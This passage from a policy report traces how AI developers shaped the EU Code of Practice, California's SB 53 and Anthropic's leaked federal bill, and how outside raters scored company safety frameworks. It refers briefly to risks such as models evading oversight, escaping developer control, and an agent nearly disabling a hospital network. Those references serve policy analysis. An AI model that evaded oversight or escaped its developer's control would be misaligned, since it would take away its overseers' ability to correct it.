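The public reporting requirement became narrower. The second draft required providers to publish their frameworks and reports on their models, with redactions for security and commercial secrets. Google called the transparency requirements excessive and said they went beyond the AI Act. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The final text keeps that limit, asks only for summaries, and exempts similarly safe models.

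The drafters said they had made the change to align the Code with the Act, and admitted that publishing these documents was already common practice in the industry. They may well have had no choice, since a code meant to show compliance with a law is hard to justify when it requires more than the law does. But the Code now requires less than many companies were already doing, so a company could publish less than its competitors and still comply.

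### Less early warning for the AI Office

Early adequacy assessments are the clearest case where companies won a change that others opposed. The third draft required providers to send the AI Office an assessment of each new model within four weeks of notifying the office that the model had met, or would meet, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. That threshold depends on the computing power used in training, so a company may know that a model will meet it long before the model is finished. Under the draft, the AI Office could therefore learn about the risks during development.

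The assessment would have included forecasts of the model's abilities, the company's plans for testing and safeguards, and any risks that might arise before release, such as a model making the company's own researchers five times as productive. If serious risks arose during development, the company would have had to update the assessment at later milestones.

Microsoft asked the drafters to delete this measure. It argued that an assessment written before training was complete would be premature and misleading, because the most useful tests come later. It proposed moving the appropriate parts into the company's framework and the report due at release.

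The final text does almost exactly that. A provider must settle its framework within four weeks of notifying the AI Office, and at least two weeks before release. The framework still includes forecasts, but providers don't have to make a separate early assessment of each model. They give the information about a particular model in the report due when it goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately supply an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

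The Ada Lovelace Institute, a civil society organisation, welcomed the sharing of information before deployment and asked the drafters to make it more robust, because that would improve the chances of finding risks in time. A developer had asked for the provision to be deleted, and the developer's solution appeared in the final text.

Even so, Microsoft may not have caused the change. In March, before Microsoft sent its paper, the drafters wrote that they expected to streamline this part further. Other providers had also complained about the paperwork. Because the drafters linked their earlier simplification to providers' complaints, the verdict for providers as a group is stronger than "consistent with influence", but the verdict for Microsoft alone is not.

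Early forecasts are useful if an AI system might be dangerous inside the company before its release, even though Microsoft was right that they can be wrong. The third draft's example was meant to catch that case, and a report at release would come too late to help.

### Near-misses, manipulation and testing in use

Microsoft wanted providers to report only confirmed serious incidents and to decide for themselves whether to report near-misses. The second draft had only encouraged providers to report near-misses. The third required a provider reporting a serious incident to include any similar near-misses it knew of. Microsoft objected that the scope of this requirement was unclear and went beyond the AI Act.

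The drafters softened the wording but kept the duty. A final incident report must still cover patterns, such as near-misses, that can reasonably be linked to the incident. A provider may now also have to review its framework or update its report on a model because of a near-miss, and it must consider near-misses when identifying risks. If an employee stops an AI agent just before it disables a hospital's network, the provider may have to reconsider its safeguards, but it doesn't have to file an incident report for the near-miss alone.

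Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every provider must assess. It argued that manipulation depends on context and is hard to measure in a model by itself, and that Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits manipulative techniques in AI systems. The drafters kept the risk but rewrote its definition. The final version covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions the danger to democratic processes.

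Both arguments came from a broader request to separate models from systems. A model is the trained program, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot with access to email. The Act has separate rules for systems, and Microsoft did not want model providers to take on the duties of companies that build systems. That division is reasonable, but a model may be dangerous only when it has tools. Testing the model alone might show that it can describe a cyberattack, but not that it can carry one out when given access to a computer.

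The drafters accepted part of Microsoft's case. The second draft had obliged some providers to make licensees test the model in the licensees' own products. The third draft dropped that duty and required providers to take reasonably foreseeable systems into account. Under the final text, the safety chapter applies to models and not to systems, but the assessment still covers foreseeable uses. A provider that sells its own system must also monitor the model inside it. Because the Act separates duties for models from duties for systems, it explains these changes at least as well as lobbying does.

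A smaller change concerned the languages used in testing. The second draft mentioned major European languages "or other languages the model is claimed to support". Under the third, providers were to make best efforts to cover all major European languages as well as others the model supported, although some abilities, such as programming, might be best tested in English. Microsoft wanted to limit tests to languages the provider claimed to support, because good tests in other languages were scarce. The main rule on evaluations in the final text refers to the relevant "modalities", such as text and images, and names no languages. The drafters may have done this for Microsoft's reason or simply to shorten the text. Either way, the omission weakens the rule, because safeguards that work in English may fail in a language nobody tested.

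### How illegal discrimination left the mandatory list

The second draft listed five risks that every provider had to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. Discrimination covered, for example, using a biased model for important decisions about large numbers of people.

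Google and Microsoft reportedly used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be removed from the list. Their short papers on the second draft do not mention it, though Google asks in its paper for a list of risks that companies can effectively reduce at the model level. Identical wording would suggest that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it would not show whether they persuaded the drafters.

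The third draft moved discrimination from the mandatory list to "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. A provider had to assess one of these risks only if it was reasonably foreseeable to the provider and specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.

The drafters gave two reasons. They wanted to focus on risks specific to those abilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They also thought that other rules dealt better with some serious risks they had removed, and named the EU's data protection law, its two main laws on online platforms, and the AI Act's rules for AI systems.

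Members of the European Parliament objected in a letter to letting companies ignore risks to fundamental rights, and civil society groups protested this too. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft. The critics had their own legal argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

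Both sides could therefore cite the same definition. An effect on fundamental rights can count as a systemic risk, but only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities. Discrimination often isn't, since a simple program for sorting job applications can reject women unfairly, and a more capable model might do so less often. Even the second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, while it linked manipulation to abilities such as persuasion.

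That difference helps to explain why the drafters removed discrimination and kept manipulation, although Microsoft's argument that other rules already covered the problem applied to both. But it doesn't explain why they had listed discrimination three months earlier, when the Act's definition was the same. They may have reconsidered the law, given way to companies, or done both. Their published reasons are credible, so the change is consistent with company influence but doesn't prove it.

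The final text restored some of what the critics wanted. When a provider compiles its list of possible systemic risks, it must now draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic, and describes this process in its report to the AI Office. The possible sources of risk now also include abilities that could cause persistent and serious violations of fundamental rights.

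Suppose a provider expects employers to use its model to rank job applicants. The second draft, from December 2024, required the provider to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and analyse it. The third draft let the provider leave discrimination out if it saw no discrimination risk specific to advanced abilities. The final text requires the provider to consider discrimination and explain its conclusion, and the AI Office can see that reasoning. But the provider can still conclude that the risk is not systemic because older programs create the same problem. The critics therefore won a weaker duty than the one in the second draft.

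### Did the drafters copy the companies' list of risks?

The final mandatory list contains weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The drafters don't cite companies' own frameworks in their published reasons for the list, although those frameworks usually cover at least biological weapons and cyberattacks.

In the second draft, they explained how they had chosen the risks. Each had to fit the Act's definition, and they preferred harms that would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to spread. They also considered whether major international reports recognised a risk and whether a provider could assess it. Under a criterion called "established practice", they considered whether providers, scientists or others had shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. This was the closest they came to citing companies, and it meant that work by either a company or a university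 could help a risk onto the list.

The drafters removed these practical criteria from the third draft, explaining that the criteria might change and could depend on a company's situation. In the final text, they justified the mandatory list by citing the nature and sources of the risks and "international approaches", which the Act required them to take into account.

Companies influenced the Code's methods more than its explanation of the risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments. The final glossary supports this by defining "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, although the Code's "state of the art" standard goes further.

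One clause can be traced to Commitment VIII of the Seoul text. The drafters cited it in the second draft when they asked providers to disclose whether outsiders would have a say in decisions to develop or release a model. Their notes stressed that providers did not have to give outsiders a say. The final text keeps the disclosure duty and still lets providers decide whether to include outsiders.

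## United States: laws that rest on developers' own frameworks, and Anthropic's draft bill

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to every large frontier developer, unlike the EU Code, which binds only the companies that sign it. But each developer still sets much of the standard, because the law requires it to write and follow its own safety framework.

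### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves to the company

A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer's framework must explain its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the danger that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

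The statute itself defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

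| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The thresholds and the safeguards |
| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether to raise or lower its standard |
| New models | Publish a summary of risk assessments at release | Which tests to run and what result is acceptable |
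| External evaluation | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Who tests, for how long and with what access |
| Models used internally | Send the state summaries of risk assessments | The schedule, if it has a reasonable alternative to every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Very little |
| Whistleblowers | Don't retaliate; provide an anonymous channel | Very little |

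Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 has legal force. California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its own framework. That is a small sum for the largest developers, so bad publicity may deter them more.

The same rule gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose Company A's framework promises two months of outside testing before each release, and Company B's promises outside testing "where useful". If both release a model after a week of outside testing, only Company A has broken the law.

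A developer can also lower its standard without asking permission, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It can keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

SB 53 requires a kind of document that Anthropic and ARC Evals had introduced as voluntary, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York law requires one too. This fits the pattern of agenda-setting.

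### What developers asked for in California

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener made both changes. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, but Newsom vetoed it.

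Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described that episode in a post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a full translation. Amodei recalled asking other companies what they objected to, sketching alternative structures for the bill and writing most of Anthropic's letter himself. He had concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict.

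A written request, a matching change and a participant's account all suggest that the developer influenced the bill. This evidence is much stronger than any for developers' influence on the Seoul commitments, though the bill never became law.

The record on SB 53 is more mixed. The bill's first version protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Wiener added the duty to publish a framework, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. The July version also required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final text does not.

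Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before the final votes. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it, partly because it covered only large developers. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got little of this, since the final law lets California accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own only for incident reports.

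Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's author then had to compromise so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. Participants rarely say that a bill was weakened to accommodate a company. But Amodei did not name the company or the clause, and he was answering critics who said that Anthropic had backed a diluted law. The audit requirement is the obvious candidate for the clause, though legislators could also have dropped it to avoid a second veto, or because they doubted that enough qualified auditors would exist by 2030.

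He also argued that the weaker law was useful because it let Anthropic press for stronger bills in five other states and help pass what he considers the country's strongest law, in Illinois. At least one of those bills has divided the industry. In Massachusetts, a Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other big technology companies about it. An account of what industry wanted from any American bill is therefore unreliable unless it names the companies.

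### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that the plan gave far more detail on preemption (federal law overriding state law) than on risk thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Anthropic soon faced a similar complaint.

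On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) give the fullest accounts of the draft's terms.

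Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could also certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

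According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The draft bill let evaluators certify themselves and lacked that protection, so on this point it was weaker than both Anthropic's public position and the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also have made a dangerous model hard to block. Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, reached the level of harm set in California law, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. No other agency or official could have suspended a model.

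If an evaluator found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody was known to be trying, Commerce would have to prove that the danger was imminent. The court would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

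The two bills were closer on state laws than the reaction suggests. Both would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but keep state laws on child safety. Only Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. For that reason, Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

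Preemption matters more when no agency can update the federal rules. Hashim reports that Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, the minimum requirements written in 2026 would also have been the legal maximum on those subjects until Congress acted. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argued that a bill overriding so many state laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

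The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that automate AI research. He still thought the draft read as if business interests had won out over safety.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's June framework in legislative language, and that the draft left out newer ideas. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

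He conceded less on the power to block. Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, but with safeguards against abuse of the power. He added that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds borrowed from California.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that workplace accidents are a poor comparison for mistakes that can't be undone. He noted that even under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without warning the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He wrote that the government had already done something similar to Anthropic's Fable 5, but without proper procedure. That experience gives Anthropic both a self-interested and a fair reason to want court review.

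Amodei went further than Cimino in December. In the post that 凤凰网 translated, he called the draft's preemption too broad and said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. But he defended court review. In his view, an agency with unlimited power to block models is under no pressure to work rigorously and may approve more of them, while an agency that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter.

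That could be true, but he gave no example. It is also an argument for making the agency give reasons, not for having the court ignore the evaluators' expertise or count only the harms of blocking.

The leak is unusually good evidence of what a developer was prepared to accept, because it contains exact clauses that the company did not expect the public to read. It can't be evidence that the company influenced a law, because Congress has not passed one.

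### The November proposals

Amodei set out a stricter plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training as well as releases.

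In December, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He promised that Anthropic would support or propose amendments to state and federal bills, depending on how well they fit the five principles. The plan is much more demanding than the October draft, but it is an outline without legislative text, which is where the October draft's problems were.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still found it too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is too short for that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wanted the country to pause AI research and development while seeking one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly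 because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Two opposite charges of capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked the November plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture" because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups can't. He also wrote that these costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In September he had already dismissed the alarm over AI as a political ploy for major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

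Hashim complained that, in the October draft, a developer had written rules too weak to restrain itself. Sacks made Stigler's complaint, that strict rules protect established companies. Both accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but they are discussing different texts and would want opposite corrections. Criticism from both sides is not evidence that Anthropic found the right balance.

The arithmetic behind Sacks's charge is sound. A $5 million yearly audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. But the audit harms the small company only if it has to buy one. SB 53 would not require that company to write a framework, because its revenue is far below $500 million. A similar cut-off in federal law would remove most of the burden Sacks describes.

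VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. This is a reason to regulate some small developers, but it means those developers would bear the burden of regulation. Amodei answered that he had read about the economics of capture while working on SB 1047. He decided that capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes little sense.

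The history of SB 1047 also counts against Sacks. If large developers saw strict rules as a way to hold back newcomers, some of them should have welcomed the bill, but Amodei recalls that they all hated it. The episode is weaker evidence about Anthropic today. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was not yet a large company in 2024, and a company's interest in fixed costs can change as it grows.

Evidence for the charge of weakness is easier to find, since SB 53 does not require audits and the October draft provides for self-certified evaluators. Some critics would rather keep developers out of the drafting. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

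Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Licensing evaluators would address Bullock's objection, but it would probably also raise their fees, and Sacks objects to that cost. Exempting companies with low revenue protects start-ups from the cost, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

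## Ratings that used government guidance as the standard

Outside reviewers scored developers against the UK list four days after the government released it. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published a rapid review of six companies' safety policies. The best of the six fulfilled 82% of the list.

### Six companies against 42 practices

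The list's nine headings cover 42 recommended practices. Fifteen researchers, including specialists in AI alignment, regulation, forecasting and security, compared these practices with the policies the companies had just published. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met, and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked each score. The maximum score was 84 points, and the reviewers set grades from A (90% or more) to F (below 50%).

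| Company | Score | Grade | Strength | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Capability scaling | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Internal approval for using data in research | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
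| Meta | 48% | F | Research on AI risks | Security of model weights; misuse |

Capability scaling was a common weakness because only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. OpenAI was still writing one, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Meta's low score partly reflects its support for releasing models openly, since a company that gives away a model's weights can't protect them from theft and has less control over misuse.

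Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI scored 74%, about one point out of 84 below Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which each scored 75%. Companies can also benefit from being vague because of the middle mark. A company that "maybe" met every practice would get 50%, more than Meta did. The reviewers invited criticism of their method and published their spreadsheet so that readers could substitute their own scores.

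A bigger limitation is that the ratings scored what companies had written. The government published its detailed practices only when the companies' replies came out, so a company could lose points for not mentioning a practice that it followed. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data.

The reviewers called the 42 practices "best practice", but the UK government said that best practices for frontier AI had not yet been established and that its list left out some valuable measures. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) named independent risk assessment as one glaring omission, so a company could have scored 100% without it.

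### Where the list separated companies

Companies had helped to shape the list, but their scores still ranged from 48% to 82%, so their involvement had not made the standard so easy that everyone passed. The ceiling problem did affect individual practices. For example, an outstanding research programme earned no more points than an adequate one under the recommendation to conduct research to advance AI safety. All six companies met that recommendation, and the reviewers thought this might mean that its wording was too broad.

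No company met either of two practices: letting outsiders examine its training data, and preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Both belong to the two areas that officials had presented as additions to companies' July 2023 promises. Safety research, which every company passed, was among those promises. Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, but they are what one would expect if guidance is easiest to satisfy where it repeats what companies already say they do.

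The section on capability scaling had a different effect. It closely resembled Anthropic's policy, and it put Anthropic ahead of companies that had not yet written such a policy. A standard based on one company's practice can therefore distinguish companies well for a while, but it measures how far the others have caught up with that company.

The reviewers' most urgent recommendation was that the other five companies publish scaling policies, and METR now lists a safety framework from each of the six. The 2023 scores are out of date as a ranking, and a reviewer using the same list today would probably find smaller differences on scaling. That would be progress in transparency, but the quality of the new documents would still need to be checked separately.

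### A closer look at Anthropic's policy

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's original scaling policy with the British advice on capability scaling. Anthropic had scored highest in the 2023 review, and they examined it in more detail.

That part of the list contains 27 detailed recommendations. Four researchers each chose six that they considered essential, in the sense that a scaling policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. They kept the eight that at least two researchers had chosen, then combined two on thresholds, which left seven. They then judged Anthropic's policy in words, without a score.

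| Practice | Judgment of Anthropic's 2023 policy | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good mix of forecasts and tests | Allow for tests that underestimate a model |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Good during training, limited after release | Add human monitoring, such as round-the-clock security teams |
| Set specific risk thresholds | Too vague, and probably too high | Set absolute limits for each type of harm |
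| Proceed only with safeguards in place | Strong | Other companies should do the same |
| Tell the government when a model crosses a threshold | Mentioned only for an extreme emergency | Report at level 3 or level 4 |
| Prepare to pause | Strong | Other companies should do the same |
| Let outsiders verify compliance | Audits only from level 4 | Start at level 3, and check results as well as methods |

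Their most important criticism was of the thresholds. Anthropic had tentatively said that a model would reach level 4 if AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that AI would pose as much risk in that area as everything else combined. They cited an estimate that, without any help from AI, there was about a 1% chance each year of a biological disaster killing more than 1,000 people.

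Regulators in other industries tolerate far less risk. In a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the most lenient limit was a 0.01% chance per year. On these figures, a model could pose 100 times that risk before reaching level 4. The researchers suggested setting the level 4 threshold within the range of those official limits, and the level 3 threshold 100 times lower. At the lenient end of that range, level 3 would start at a yearly risk of 0.0001% and level 4 at 0.01%.

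They also objected to defining the threshold relative to other risks. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk from other sources to 10% a year, the risk from AI could rise to 10% before a model counted as level 4. A company could choose the highest available estimate of the other risks to make its model look acceptable.

The factor of 100 is rough because it depends on one estimate of biological risk and on a literal reading of wording that Anthropic called tentative. It also measures risk before safeguards, although a model near level 4 would already have the level 3 protections. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million yearly chance with much confidence for a technology this new, and the researchers called their numbers very tentative. They wanted a government body or an industry association to eventually set standard thresholds.

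Still, the British government had asked for specific, testable thresholds without saying how much risk was too much. The researchers could use the guidance to call Anthropic's thresholds vague, but they needed limits from other industries to argue that the thresholds were too high. They were then judging whether the policy was adequate, as well as whether it followed the guidance. The 2023 reviewers had praised Anthropic's section on scaling. Both judgments can be right, because Anthropic had the kind of policy that the government recommended, but its thresholds may have been too high.

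Anthropic has since weakened its policy on one of the seven practices and strengthened it on another. It has dropped its general commitment to pause, which the researchers had wanted other companies to copy. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes rules on how Anthropic selects external reviewers and what access they get. New laws have also changed what companies must tell governments, so the 2024 comparison is now mainly useful as an example of method.

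### Grading the Seoul promises

In February 2025, days after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog non-profit, released grades for the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

The Midas Project applied a harder test than METR's later count, which includes Meta and xAI among the twelve companies with a framework because it records only whether a suitable document exists. The Midas Project also considered what the documents contained, and found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies. By its account, six companies had fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise and still had vague thresholds, which is possible because the commitments let each company define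 its own. A strict compliance grade would have given those six full marks, but The Midas Project gave none of them more than a B-, so its grades must also reflect its own view of quality.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent figures, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of its nine companies had signed the commitments. Two of the seven, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. The institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress.

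These entries are weak evidence of whether the companies would stop work on a dangerous model. Elsewhere in the index, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, but their entries for the Seoul commitments still show that they signed and published. A tracker that counts documents won't detect when a company keeps its framework but removes the most demanding promise from it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

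### No full rating against the EU Code

No rater appears to have published scores for how well providers follow the measures in the EU Code's safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute records only who signed. It also shows its reviewers which parts of the Code and of American state laws relate to each topic, but tells them this is context, not a marking scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted in December 2025 that some of its criteria resemble provisions in the Code, and left closer alignment to future work.

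The lack of public evidence may be one reason. Providers don't have to publish more than summaries, so outsiders can't check many of the measures. Mistral, for example, signed the Code and has published no safety framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office privately, or it may not have written one.

The Code is also hard to turn into a marking scheme. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for a single measure, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The checklist is based on an analysis of the measure's wording, its purpose and the surrounding law, and on practice in other safety-critical industries. A rater would have to do similar work for every measure.

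A compliance grade based on the third draft of the Code might not have distinguished much between the leading companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared that draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found that, for most of the safety measures, at least five companies had already published something relevant. But a relevant sentence in a company document doesn't show that the company fulfils the measure, and the report says it is not meant to indicate legal compliance.

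The final Code could set a higher standard for full marks than the British list because it requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR (2025) reads this as a duty to meet best practice and go beyond it. A rater who applied this reading could not give a company full marks for merely matching others. However, the rater would first have to decide what counts as the state of the art, which would require outside knowledge.

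The closest substitute for a Code rating comes from *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on the four risks that every provider must assess, using 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. The last column gives each company's position on the Code, as the Future of Life Institute records it.

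| Provider | Overall | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 (B+) | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 67.5 (B) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | Signed |
| xAI | 59.6 (C+) | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | Safety chapter only |
| Z.ai | 59.3 (C+) | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | No public position |
| Google | 50.9 (C) | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | Signed |
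| Alibaba | 48.3 (C) | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | No public position |
| Meta | 33.9 (D+) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | Declined |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 (D) | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | No public position |
| Mistral | 17.9 (F+) | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | Signed |

Signatories have both the best and the worst scores, so signing is weak evidence of how a company's models behave. Seven of the nine providers scored worst on manipulation, the risk that Microsoft had asked the drafters to remove from the mandatory list.

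The researchers reworded each question in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work task with documents and pressure to finish the job. They counted only answers to these new versions, because a model might have memorised the originals. Where a question had no fixed answer, two AI models graded the response, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The choice is awkward because those two companies had the best scores, but in a sample the AI graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

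In 17% of the sampled cases, a human checker thought the reworded version no longer tested the same harm. This happened most often with manipulation, so the low scores there are less reliable than the others.

The grades also depend on settings that readers can change. One setting counts only a model's worst answer to each question, which lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Another lowers the scores of more capable models, since they could do more damage if they misbehaved. If *s* is a model's safety score, *c* its capability on a 100-point scale and *w* the weight given to capability, the adjusted score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets 80 if *w* is 0, about 57 if *w* is 0.5, and 40 if *w* is 1.

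Emmerson and colleagues don't present the index as a measure of legal compliance, and it can't show whether a provider followed the Code's procedures. They asked 21 volunteers to try the website. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest a real danger that readers will take a high grade as proof of safety (the second half of the ceiling problem), even when a rater explains the limits.

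### What scores based on documents leave out

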